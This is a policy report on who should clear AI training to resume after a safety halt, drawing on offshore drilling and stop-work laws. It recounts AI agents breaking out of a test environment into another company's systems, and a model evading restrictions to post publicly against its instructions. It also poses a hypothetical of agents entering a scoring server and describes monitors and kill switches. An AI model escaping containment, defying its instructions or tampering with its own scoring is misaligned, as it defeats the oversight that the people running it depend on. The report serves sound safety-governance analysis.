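# Who authorizes resumption after a safety halt at an AI developer

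## What a safety halt is and what lifting one involves

Companies that build large AI models sometimes stop work on one because someone in the company or in a government believes that continuing would be dangerous. They may stop training the model, letting their own staff use it or releasing it to the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped parts of its training at least twice in the second half of 2026. A stop costs money every day because expensive computers stand idle or do less useful work, the launch date slips and competitors keep going. Eventually somebody has to authorize the work to start again, and this report is about who that should be.

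Developers feel the losses from a halt early. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research while it rebuilt the security of the systems on which its models train. The company had begun that work after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By November, OpenAI's leaders were citing the competitive disadvantage of a later pause as a reason for common industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The harm that a halt prevents may never become visible, so whoever decides when to lift it is mostly under pressure to resume.

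The law offers little guidance on stopping an AI system or resuming its operation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

### The terms

A safety halt is a stop to the training, internal use or release of an AI model because of a safety concern. A delay caused by a lack of chips does not count. Resumption means restarting some or all of the halted work. Developers seldom restart everything at once. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI first restored a restricted way of running code, then went through its research jobs one by one, letting some continue and holding others back for changes. A staged restart is a resumption that proceeds in steps, each with its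 own condition.

Clearance is an authorized person's decision that halted work may resume. The approver is the person or body that must agree before work resumes. An override lifts a halt against the judgement of the person or body that imposed or upheld it. Suppose an engineer stops a job and her manager later restarts it. If she agrees that the problem is gone, he has cleared the job. If she still thinks the job is dangerous, he has overridden her, though the company's rules may allow him to do so.

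The default rule determines whether a halt continues or lapses if nobody decides. It will settle a fair number of cases, because people are busy or asleep and meetings get postponed. The default can easily be left unclear, as it is in one detailed proposal. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a US government project to build AI that matches humans at all cognitive work, where any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Keeping the halt in place for more than about an hour would require a senior person's signature, and longer halts would require signatures from more senior people. That implies a halt lapses when no one signs. But the proposal also has the technical teams argue the case for safety before a board before training resumes, which implies a halt continues until someone acts. The two provisions are consistent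 only if the board always considers the case before the halt lapses.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the signatures as a check on staff who might use halts to sabotage the project under the guise of safety. If halts lapse, a bad one does less damage, but a superior who dislikes a good one can end it by doing nothing.

### Who imposed the halt

Whether the party that halted the work should also lift the halt depends on who that party is.

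Many dangerous industries give workers stop-work authority, the right to stop a task they believe is dangerous, and at Toyota anyone on the production line may pull a cord that stops the line. Such a halt is based on what one worker saw. She is the obvious person to ask whether the concern has been resolved, but the people who want work to resume usually outrank her, and she may not have the expertise to judge the repair.

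Under the arrangement that OpenAI described in August 2026, software monitors training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A person then has to end the pause, and it matters who that person is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different monitor, for models that work alone for hours or days. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue after judging the alarm to be false. This is convenient and probably sensible for a programming session, but it means that the person who approves resumption is also the one waiting for the result.

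In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can quickly cut off a research job from the model it uses. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each job gets an identifying number that OpenAI ties to an approved safety case, and the software that runs the model checks this number before producing any output. Once a person or monitor marks the job as stopped, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) makes clear that the job's own code keeps running but receives no output from the model. If Control Room breaks down, the model stops producing output for all research jobs. Control Room does not speed up the human decisions. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor intervenes, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, and how long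 the job stays stopped depends on management.

Management can usually lift a halt it imposed itself, unless a rule requires another party's agreement. In August 2026, OpenAI held back Astra, a model then in development, because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. A White House official told reporters that the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Notifying the government in this way does not give it authority over when work resumes.

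Resumption is simpler to authorize, at least on paper, when a board or government ordered the halt. Executives must go back to the board if it ordered the halt, and a company that restarts on its own during a government halt breaks the order. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company disputed the grounds for the order but still had to wait. Perez recounts that access came back in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited.

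The rule that whoever calls a halt also decides when to lift it works tolerably when that person or body ranks above everyone who wants to restart. Monitors cannot make that decision at all, an employee can make it only if her superiors have bound themselves to respect it, and when management makes it, management is clearing itself to restart.

### Who decides, on what showing, and who can reverse it

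Discussions of restart authority tend to conflate three questions: who decides, what that person needs to see before approving a restart, and who can reverse the decision afterwards. A company can answer any one of them well and still have a bad arrangement.

Deciding is a separate role from advising and overseeing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. US offshore drilling rules give the final say to one person on each facility, the ultimate work authority, whom the operator designates.

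Lifting a halt also involves showing that it is safe to resume. In safety engineering, the usual way to do this is with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular operational context. This definition doesn't settle how much the team must show. It might have to show only that it has closed the gap that let the problem through, as Anthropic did in June with its filter, or it might have to show that the same type of problem will not recur by another route, which is far harder. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A rule that required the engineer to prove the danger would lead to many more restarts from the same facts.

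An approver who accepts a developer's word that a repair works has weaker evidence than one who has had somebody test it. In October 2026, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

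A company can reverse a reviewer's decision either to refuse clearance or to grant it. If the chief executive can set a refusal aside within the hour, the reviewer has only given advice, whatever their title. A mistaken clearance does less damage when the engineer can stop the run again the next night, so the company can grant clearance on thinner evidence. How cautious an approver needs to be depends a good deal on how easily someone can reverse the decision.

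### Pausing a run and recalling a release

Much of the work halted in 2026 was reinforcement learning (RL), which OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes as training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. In an RL run, the model tries many tasks, often with tools such as a command line or a web browser. A scoring program rewards successful attempts, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

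The software periodically saves a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to continue. Engineers can stop a run and later resume it from the last copy, losing the work done since that copy and the time the run was stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the technical process of pausing a single run "uncomplicated" and expects the delay to come from getting permission. But if the scoring program has been rewarding the behaviour that caused the alarm, the latest copy will already have some of that behaviour trained in, and the engineers may have to return to an older one. The approver then has to clear the choice of copy too.

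A public release is harder to undo. Customers build products on the model, and its output spreads. If the developer has published the weights, other people hold copies that nobody can recall. A small incident at OpenAI illustrates how quickly output can spread. A model in limited internal use got around its restrictions and posted a training trick to a public contest page, although its instructions were to report only on the company's internal chat. Staff closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The trick was harmless, but an attack method would have spread the same way.

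This is a reason to ask for more before a release than before a training restart. OpenAI requires a safety review each time a model advances from research to use by employees, and from there to outside customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But restoring the saved copy of a model doesn't undo what the agents did elsewhere during the run. A training restart is easy to reverse only as long as the agents stay inside their enclosure, and it is doubtful that they will when the halt follows an escape.

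### An invented case: the run that stopped at night

Suppose a developer is training a model on programming tasks in an RL run. The run uses several hundred agents, each a copy of the model working with tools. They have instructions not to access one internal server, because it holds the programs that score their work. At two in the morning, the engineer on duty sees in the logs that some agents have been opening files on that server. She cannot tell how many, or whether they changed anything. She halts the run and writes a short note.

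The launch is due in three weeks, and the run needs most of that time. The company judges the run's manager on meeting the launch date. By nine, a colleague has found a password left in a configuration file. He proposes to cancel the password and block the agents from the server, which would take an hour. The manager would like to restart at ten.

The fix addresses how the agents got in, but not why they went in against their instructions or whether the scoring rewarded them for it.

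Five candidates could give clearance. The engineer knows what she saw and why it alarmed her, including some things her note will not have conveyed, but she has not studied the fix and has been up all night. The manager knows more than anyone else about the run, the repair, the schedule and the cost of a lost day, but he also has the most to lose if clearance is refused. A reviewer from a safety team outside the manager's chain of command would have the note and access to the logs, but might need two days to read them properly. The board's members know nothing yet. They will learn of the halt from a summary written by the executives, and will probably ask those same executives whether the repair is sound. An outside body, whether a regulator or an evaluator under contract, may not know that the run exists, and would need access to the logs and people able to read them before it could form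 a view.

At nine in the morning, the candidates with the least stake in the launch also know the least about what happened overnight. Within two days the reviewer could know nearly as much as the manager, but the manager will care about his launch date however long they wait. He will also point out that those two days come out of twenty-one. Much therefore depends on what happens to the halt by default. If it lapses unless somebody senior renews it, the manager can get his restart by leaving the engineer's note unanswered. If it continues, he has to persuade someone to lift it.

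## The offshore rule: one designated manager decides

If the halted run in that example had been a drilling job in US federal waters, everyone on site would have known which one person could restart it. The rule is in two short sections of the federal regulations, 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931, which the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the Interior Department's offshore safety regulator, adopted in 2013. Their wording had not changed by August 2026, according to the government's online code, the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. In June 2026, the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) changed the industry standards that the offshore rules cite but left these two sections alone. BSEE's *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025) lists a further revision of the safety-management rules.

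### What the two sections require

Section 250.1930 first requires the operator, the company responsible for the drilling, to give everyone on the facility, including contractors' staff, the responsibility and authority to stop work or decline a task when an imminent danger exists. They must be able to do so without fear of reprisal. The danger can be any condition, activity or practice that one could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

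Anyone who receives the order to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, because abandoning a half-finished operation can create a new danger.

Work may resume when the person on the facility who holds ultimate work authority determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". The first finding means the worker who called the halt may have been wrong from the start, while the second means the worker may well have been right and somebody has since fixed the problem. The same person therefore judges both the halt and the repair, and may lift the halt while the worker still objects.

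The clause also keeps work stopped until the holder of the authority decides, however long that takes. The decision must then be put in writing "as soon as practicable", which can be after the crew has gone back to work. The section does not specify what the record must contain. The record-keeping rules set a retention period for stop-work training records but do not mention resumption records, so the general six-year period presumably applies to the latter.

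Under section 250.1931, the operator chooses who holds ultimate work authority, taking into account the Coast Guard's rules on who is in charge of an offshore facility. Everyone aboard must know at all times who has this authority and who is in charge of each job, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. When several facilities work together, attached or close by, the operator must identify one person with authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, the person with ultimate work authority may take whatever action he or she judges most effective.

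### Two commanders on the Deepwater Horizon

The rules followed the loss of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and leased to BP. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers and destroyed the rig, and the oil spill caused billions of dollars in damage.

Two people shared command of the rig. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was latched to the well, and the master, the ship's captain, was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency. Bryant's Maritime Blog (2011) describes this arrangement and the concern the Coast Guard expressed about it in its report. On the night of the explosion, the rig was latched to the well and in an emergency, so someone had to recognize the emergency and command then had to pass from the manager to the master during it.

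The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) investigated the disaster jointly with BSEE's predecessor, then the Interior Department's offshore regulator. Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3* recounts that the investigators picked out the dual command, among other subjects, almost at once. At a hearing in August 2010, Captain Hung Nguyen of the Coast Guard asked Paul Johnson, the Transocean manager who supervised the rig's drilling from land, whether he was clear about who had been in charge. "I'm not sure," Johnson replied. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reported that the lack of a clear leader added to the chaos aboard.

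BP also had its own representative on the rig, known as the company man. According to the maritime news site gCaptain, Nguyen described the operation as a three-legged stool of installation manager, master and company man, and complained that little of it was well coordinated. The site disputed his suggestion that rigs normally have a separate manager and master.

All of this is good evidence that a rig needs one commander in an emergency, but weaker evidence about who should authorize a restart. The testimony concerns who should have been giving orders once the rig was in trouble, and nobody describes a crew that stopped a job and then resumed it on the wrong person's word. The regulator extended the lesson from emergencies to restarts.

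The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2011), the government's official journal, on September 14, 2011. The joint investigation published its final report the same day (BOEMRE, *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Releases Final Report*, 2011). The proposal cited the disaster as a reason for the rule and noted that inquiries into its causes were still under way. Its passage on ultimate work authority does not mention the rig's two commanders, but the International Association of Drilling Contractors (2011), whose members included every contractor then operating a mobile drilling unit in US waters, called the rulemaking "clearly a reaction to the Macondo incident".

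### How the regulator answered its critics

BSEE received 35 sets of comments and replied to them when it published the final rule in the Federal Register (2013). One commenter objected to the restart clause, arguing that the holder of ultimate work authority might not always be the right person to restart a stopped job and that the task's immediate supervisor would be a better choice. BSEE replied that the holder is responsible for safety and operations across the facility and is therefore "best qualified" to decide when a crew goes back to work.

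This argument is weak, because being responsible for a facility doesn't give anyone knowledge of a particular valve, and the supervisor probably knows the job better. BSEE could have made a stronger case by pointing out that the supervisor sees only his own crew's work, while someone in charge of the whole facility can see, for example, that the job is safe only if the crane next to it stays idle. The supervisor also has an interest in restarting because he has to finish the job.

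Another commenter pointed out that some platforms have no permanent crew, only workers who come for the day, and that the person who holds authority over them may be on another platform or on shore. The commenter asked BSEE to drop the requirement that the holder be on the facility. BSEE kept it, even for platforms without a permanent crew.

The 2011 proposal would have required everyone aboard to know the name of the person holding this authority and be able to reach him or her. Several commenters preferred to designate a position, because crews rotate and a name on a notice soon goes out of date. The final rule lets the operator designate either a person or a position. If the operator designates a position, the individual still changes with every rotation, so the duty to tell everyone about a handover matters more.

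The clause on several facilities also came from the comments. The drilling contractors supported a single authority but disagreed with where the proposal placed it. They cited Cascade/Chinook, a development with seabed equipment, a floating production vessel and shuttle tankers, which a drilling rig might join for a time. They thought a rig that stayed only briefly should not automatically supply the person in charge of everything. BSEE agreed that the proposal had left a gap and added the sentence that requires one person to hold authority over the whole operation. It let the operator choose that person.

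Some commenters wanted programmes that give workers the right to stop work to remain voluntary. They said that in past accidents workers had hesitated to stop the job because they feared reprisal. BSEE replied that only a mandatory programme would make everyone aware of the duty. That is a fair point about awareness, but making the programme compulsory would not necessarily reduce workers' fear of reprisal.

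### What the holder can skip

The holder can authorize a restart without anyone else's agreement, including that of the worker who stopped the job. Laws in some other places give workers' representatives or government inspectors a say. The final rule's preamble, published in the Federal Register in 2013, recommends that workers who stop a job talk to colleagues, supervisors or safety representatives to try to resolve the problem. The regulation does not require the holder to listen to the worker who stopped the job.

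No one independent has to look at the repair either, and the holder need not wait for any set period or notify the regulator. Other parts of the offshore rules provide a partial check. If the repair changes equipment or procedures, the operator must review the change before making it and document its technical basis and its effect on safety, unless it only replaces a part with an equivalent one. Every three years, a team that must be led by an auditor unaffiliated with the operator examines the whole safety programme. A worker who still thinks the job is dangerous can stop it again or report it to BSEE anonymously. But an audit might come years after the restart, and a report to the regulator doesn't keep the work stopped in the meantime.

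The approver is therefore part of operational management. The code defines ultimate work authority as the authority to make final decisions about activities and operations on the facility. Whoever has it is responsible for both getting the work done and doing it safely, and the operator that chose this person wants the well finished.

### The case for a single approver

The best argument for this arrangement is that everyone knows who has the authority to decide, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster makes that argument hard to dismiss. But people can also know exactly who decides when the rule names two people. BSEE's own regulations already work this way at the start of a job. The crew's supervisor must write and sign an analysis of the job's hazards, everyone taking part must sign it, and the person in charge of the facility must approve it. BSEE defended the two levels of approval as "an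 extra level of safety". It is odd to require several signatures to start a routine job but only one person's decision to restart a job that somebody thought might kill people. This may be partly because a new analysis is required anyway if the conditions of the job have changed.

A single approver on the spot can decide in minutes, and offshore that speed can itself improve safety. A well is still hazardous after the crew stops work, and a long stop partway through an operation may be riskier than either finishing or never starting. But one person can't be awake all the time. The International Association of Drilling Contractors raised this problem about the hazard analyses, arguing that it was impracticable to require the ship's master to sign every one, because drilling goes on day and night and international rules entitle him to at least ten hours of rest in every 24. The same limit applies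 to restarts. Either the crew waits for the approver to wake up, or the authority passes to a deputy, which keeps decisions fast but requires frequent handovers.

Supporters can also argue that naming one person improves accountability, because that person can't blame a committee and will probably check the repair more carefully if they expect to answer for the restart. The strength of this effect depends on who reads the record of the decision, and the manager need not give reasons or send the record to anyone. BSEE penalizes the operator for a deficient safety programme, so the manager ordinarily answers only to an employer who is losing money while work is stopped. That employer will notice a mistaken refusal because it loses a day of drilling, but most mistaken clearances cause no accident and go unnoticed.

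A holder on the facility also knows the site, though BSEE based its case on the holder's responsibility rather than on this knowledge. The assumption is mostly true for a single platform, where the holder lives on site and can walk over to the job, question the worker who stopped it and look at the gas reading. This is also why BSEE's refusal to let the holder sit on shore makes sense. The assumption is less true for larger operations. The person in charge of a complex like Cascade/Chinook has to rely on reports from people on other vessels, much as a manager on shore would.

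The offshore rule suits local, visible dangers that end at a recognizable moment, such as when a leak is closed or a load is on the deck. Someone who knows the site can often see that the danger is over.

### Who would hold it over a training run

In a large training run, researchers choose the tasks and write the scoring programs, infrastructure engineers keep the computers working, and a security team guards the boundary around the agents. The computers may be in several data centres, some of which may belong to another company. A developer that copied section 250.1931 would have to put one person in charge of all of this, as the operator of a complex with several vessels must.

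A data centre manager would be a poor choice because he can cut the power but can't tell why an agent opened a file. A security lead would understand the boundary breach but might know little about the scoring. The project manager has the widest view, but in the hypothetical case that manager also has a launch in three weeks.

Under a copy of the offshore rule, he could restart at ten o'clock, once he had cancelled the password, confirmed that the agents could no longer reach the server, and recorded his determination that the danger no longer existed. He would have complied with every clause, even though nobody would know why the agents had accessed the server. Closing a leak offshore usually ends the danger, but here part of the danger may be in the model's weights, where he can't see it by inspection. An AI version of the rule would need to require a finding that covers the cause of the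 behaviour, the choice of saved copy and the route the agents took.

The requirement to be on site would need adapting too, because the holder learns very little from being in the same building as the computers. He needs access to the logs, people who can read them and the power to stop every job in the run, wherever it is. Since runs continue through the night, the authority would have to belong to a position that several people fill in turn. A junior duty officer who holds it at two in the morning will be tempted to ring the project's manager and do what he suggests.

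Speed matters less at an AI developer than on a rig. A stopped run doesn't grow more dangerous while it waits, as a well building up pressure can, unless the agents escaped and left something running elsewhere. The strongest safety reason for letting one person decide within minutes therefore mostly doesn't apply.

The developer could try to free the holder from the launch schedule by giving the authority to a head of operations whose pay and promotion depend on reliability and incidents, and leaving the launch date to somebody else. This would help and be easy to do, but the company would still appoint this person and could replace her. The offshore sections don't show how to protect her, because their ban on reprisals covers people who stop work or decline a task and doesn't mention a holder who refuses to restart work. If the authority moved up to an executive in charge of several runs,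 the holder would depend less on any one launch date. But that executive would know less about the run and would be responsible for the company's launches as a whole.

This separation is limited because the person with final say over operations is also responsible for finishing them. Someone without that responsibility is really a reviewer, who has to learn about the run from the people operating it. A developer can reasonably let one operational manager clear a false alarm or a failed monitor, where the facts are plain and a mistake is easy to reverse. When the halt concerns what the model has learned to do, knowing the site isn't enough to decide whether to resume, and the manager's interest in the schedule is most dangerous.

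## Consent of the person who stopped the work

Under the US offshore rule, a deckhand who stops a job has no formal part in deciding when it resumes. In Ontario, Norway and Sweden, the law bars managers from restarting certain stopped jobs on their own, as does a written procedure at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. Depending on the place, managers need the agreement of whoever stopped the work, a workers' representative or a government inspector.

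### Four strengths of say

If the person who stopped the work has a veto, it can't resume until she agrees. If she has a right to be heard, the approver must listen to her first but can still go ahead. She could also have a right to be told what was fixed. If she has a right to appeal, she can take a restart she thinks is wrong to someone more senior or to an outside authority, as NASA's engineers can through its formal dissent procedure.

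In the invented case, the engineer's manager wants to restart the run at ten, as soon as a colleague has cancelled the leaked password and closed off the server. If the engineer has a veto, the manager must reach her and persuade her first. She will probably ask why the agents opened the files. He doesn't know, so the run stays down until he finds out or she agrees to restart without an answer.

If the person who stopped the work only has a right to be heard, the manager still has to call her, but he can restart five minutes after the call ends. The call is still useful because he now knows of a question he can't answer, and he can't claim that nobody raised it if the restart goes badly. But a manager who has already decided to restart will treat the call as a formality.

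If she had a right to be told what was fixed, she would get a message about the password and the server. She can object if it arrives before the restart. But if she reads it at four in the afternoon, after some sleep, the run has been going for six hours, and halting the same run twice in a day takes more courage than halting it once.

The value of an appeal depends on whether the training run stays stopped until a director has heard it. If it does, the person who stopped the run has a temporary veto. If training resumes first, it may reinforce the behaviour that worried her while she waits for the director.

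Two US physics laboratories use the weaker forms. An older manual at Jefferson Lab in Virginia calls for discussing the fix with the person who identified the hazard, but a manager authorizes the restart. At SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, the *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) requires five signatures to restart a job after an imminent danger, but not the signature of the worker who stopped it. Anyone in the process who thinks the restart is unjustified may appeal to the associate laboratory director and the chief safety officer, who have both already signed the form.

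### Ontario: two members together, or one alone

Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990), in the version in force since November 2025, gives certified members the power to stop work. These are members of a workplace's joint health and safety committee, representing either workers or the employer, who have obtained a special certification.

In the ordinary procedure, a certified member who suspects dangerous circumstances asks a supervisor to investigate, and the supervisor must do so promptly, with the member present. A member who still thinks there is danger can call in a certified member from the other side. If both find danger, they may direct the employer to stop the work, and the employer must comply at once. If they disagree, either can ask a government inspector to investigate and give a written decision.

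To restart work, the employer takes steps to remedy the danger and then asks for the direction to be cancelled. Only the two members acting jointly, or an inspector, can cancel it. The employer must therefore convince either the workers' member or an inspector, since its own member's agreement isn't enough.

This protects a stop strongly once it exists, but getting one takes time. The act defines dangerous circumstances as a breach of the safety rules that endangers a worker so seriously that any delay in controlling it may cause serious harm. It still requires two investigations before the stop. A worker who can't wait may refuse the task under a separate section. But while an inspector investigates the refusal, the employer may give the task to someone else, provided that a workers' representative is present when the employer tells the replacement about the refusal and the reasons for it.

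The Ontario Labour Relations Board can place an employer under a stricter procedure if it finds that the ordinary one does not protect workers sufficiently. An employer can also adopt the stricter procedure voluntarily by writing to the committee. Under this procedure, a single certified member can direct the employer to stop work. The employer must comply before investigating, and only that member or an inspector can cancel the direction.

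That is close to the veto the engineer would want. An AI developer could voluntarily adopt a similar arrangement by naming certain staff and letting only them, or an agreed outsider, lift the halts they call.

### Norway and Sweden: the inspector as the way out

Norwegian law lets the safety representative, who acts as an intermediary between employees and employer, halt dangerous work. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work* reproduces the provision. A representative who considers employees' life or health to be in immediate danger, and sees no other way to avert it, may halt work until the authority has decided whether it may continue. The representative may halt work only to the extent they think necessary, and must report the halt and the reason for it to the employer without delay.

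Read literally, the section allows neither the employer nor the representative to lift the halt. If an electrician makes a machine safe in ten minutes and the representative is satisfied, presumably nobody waits for an inspector, but the section doesn't provide for resuming without one.

The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains that a safety representative may suspend work that poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health. If the employer accepts that the danger exists, it fixes the problem, preferably together with the representative, and work may resume when the representative agrees that it is safe. In that case, nobody needs to contact the authority.

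If the employer disputes the danger, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority can prohibit the work or let the employer resume immediately. Both sides then have three weeks to appeal to an administrative court, but the work may be finished by the time a court rules for the representative.

The authority's guidance does not separately cover an employer that agrees there is a danger but disagrees about the repair. Work would stay stopped while the representative withheld agreement, and the employer would probably call the authority. This is the dispute that matters in the engineer's case, because her manager can readily admit that she was right to stop the run and still think that cancelling the password is enough.

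Neither country's law would cover her halt, because both concern people's life and health at work, and Ontario's act has the same limit. An AI developer can borrow the design of these laws, but an engineer worried about what a model has learned can't call a labour inspector.

### Canada: a refusal that binds only the refuser

The *Canada Labour Code* (1985), which covers federally regulated workplaces, protects an employee who refuses dangerous work while the refusal goes through several stages of investigation. At the critical stage, however, management can have someone else do the work.

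The employee refuses and reports to the employer, who must investigate in the employee's presence and write a report. If that doesn't settle the matter, the employee can continue to refuse. If there is a workplace committee, one employee member and one employer member then investigate, again with the employee present, and send the employer a written report. The employer may respond with more information and ask the two members to reconsider. The employer must then decide whether a danger exists and, if so, whether the danger is a normal condition of the job or the refusal directly endangers someone else.

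An employee who disagrees with that decision may keep refusing, and the case then goes to a federal enforcement official known in the code as the Head. The Head can decline to investigate if the matter is trivial or the refusal is in bad faith, which ends the right to refuse. Otherwise, the employee may keep refusing until the Head decides. If the Head finds no danger, the employee has ten days to appeal but can't keep refusing in the meantime.

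During the Head's investigation, the employer may assign another employee to the same task only if that employee is qualified, the employer has told them about the refusal and the reasons for it, and the employer has reasonable grounds to think they will not be in danger. According to the union PSAC's *Right to refuse dangerous work*, a directive for the federal public service also bars the employer from assigning anyone else until it has notified the labour minister of a continued refusal.

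The employee therefore has a thorough right to be heard and a right to appeal, but she can withhold only her own labour. On a ship or aircraft in operation, the person in charge decides whether she may do even that. Withholding her labour has little effect on a training run, which needs hardly anyone's labour to continue and which a colleague can restart with a command. One of the Canadian conditions would still help and would take almost no effort to apply. Under it, whoever enters that command would first have to be told that the engineer objects, and why.

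### Hanford: agreement, then a representative

Contractors are cleaning up Hanford, a site that once made plutonium for the US government. The Department of Energy's *Stop Work* (2010) set out a procedure for everyone working there, including subcontractors. Any employee could stop work because of a danger to people, the facility or the environment, or even to clarify an instruction or propose an additional control.

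The supervisor then had to resolve the issue and reach "mutual agreement" with the person who stopped the work on what was needed before restarting. If they could not agree, the stop remained in place and the supervisor notified company management, a safety representative and a union safety representative. The decision then passed to the union representative and management, and work could resume once they agreed.

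A worker can keep a job stopped only until her union's representative is satisfied. Her supervisor can't restart it by deciding that she is wrong, and if there is no agreement, the work stays stopped.

The Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) replaced a 2010 version, and the contractor Central Plateau Cleanup Company still listed it as current in its *Safety Reference Documents*, updated in October 2025. The policy describes the procedure as contractually binding and notes that the labour councils' presidents concurred. It leaves "resolution of the issue" with the responsible supervisor, which a supervisor in a hurry might read as permission to decide alone. The 2010 version had the same wording alongside a requirement for mutual agreement, so the sensible reading is that the supervisor has to get the problem fixed and still needs agreement to restart.

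ExchangeMonitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* describes a case in which a single union employee stopped some of the work at the Hanford nuclear site's waste tanks late on a Monday afternoon. The employee objected to how the contractor was handling beryllium, a metal whose dust can cause lung disease. Managers and the employee met and settled the matter on Tuesday, and managers announced that the stop had been lifted. It was over by mid-afternoon, less than a day after it began.

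The Department of Energy has more control over resumption when it stops a contractor's work itself. A department contract clause at Hanford requires the contractor to send its proposed fixes to the official who called the stop, tell that official when they are complete, and wait for the department's verbal direction before restarting. The department can put this veto in the contract because it pays for the work.

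### Why her agreement is worth having

The person who stopped the work knows what the concern was. A manager who reads a two-line note about it will tend to turn the concern into a problem he knows how to solve. In the engineer's case, the manager would soon treat the leaked password as the whole incident, even if her concern was that the model had learned to look for its own marking scheme.

If the person who stopped the work must agree before it resumes, someone has to compare the repair with the original concern. Neither the five signatures at SLAC nor the offshore manager's written finding guarantees that comparison. The manager also has to explain the fix to someone who is likely to notice what it is missing.

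If the person who stopped the work agrees that it can resume, her agreement shows only that the repair addresses what worried her. The run could still be dangerous for reasons she never saw.

### Objections and replies

The person who stopped the work has only partial knowledge, so she could refuse a good repair, or accept a bad one because her colleague sounds confident. A developer can guard against the second error by making her agreement necessary but not sufficient. She decides whether the fix addresses what she saw, and someone with more expertise decides whether the run is safe. Hanford does this for radiological work, where its procedure refers managers to a separate manual for additional approvals.

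An unjustified refusal is harder to deal with, because someone with a veto who has misunderstood the repair can stop work for a long time. The usual remedy is to let a second decision-maker release the work without her consent. Ontario and Sweden use an inspector, and Hanford uses the union's representative together with management. The second decision-maker should have to hear her reasons first, or the manager will skip her and go to whoever is easier to convince.

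A veto can also be used to extract a concession, and a 2016 dispute at Hanford shows how hard it is to tell when this is happening. ExchangeMonitor's *Union Group Calls Halt to Hanford Tank Work Without Respirators* (2016) reports that a union council halted all tank farm work done without a mandatory air supply, and declared that the order would stand until everyone inside the fences had to wear one. A week earlier, the contractor had asked the council to make nights and weekends standard shifts, which it said would reduce exposure to vapours. The Stand's *Hanford work halted over safety concerns* (2016) reports that the change would also have cost workers their premium pay.

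The council's safety concern was probably sincere, though it also had good reason to welcome the leverage, and a suspicious manager could see the stop as a bargaining move. More than 50 workers had needed medical checks in the preceding months after smelling odours or having trouble breathing, although doctors cleared nearly all of them to return. The council's stated condition was air supplies, which have nothing to do with shift pay, and the contractor had been the one to bring up shifts.

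Quick review is the best protection against someone withholding consent without good reason. If an inspector will arrive by the next day, as in Sweden, a groundless refusal to let work resume delays it by only a day. Penalties also help, provided they don't punish honest mistakes. In Ontario, an employer, worker or union representative can complain to the labour board within 30 days that a certified member used the power, or failed to use it, recklessly or in bad faith, and the board can remove the member's certification. Canadian employers may be able to recover wages paid during a stoppage if the employee knew that nothing justified refusing to work. Norway instead frees the representative from liability for any loss the halt causes the business. At an AI developer, where a lost day may cost a great deal of money, few engineers would halt anything without that assurance.

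AI developers have no labour inspector to call. Someone else would have to be able to read training logs at a day's notice and overrule the engineer who stopped the work if she is mistaken. Unless the developer arranges this in advance, her boss will make that decision.

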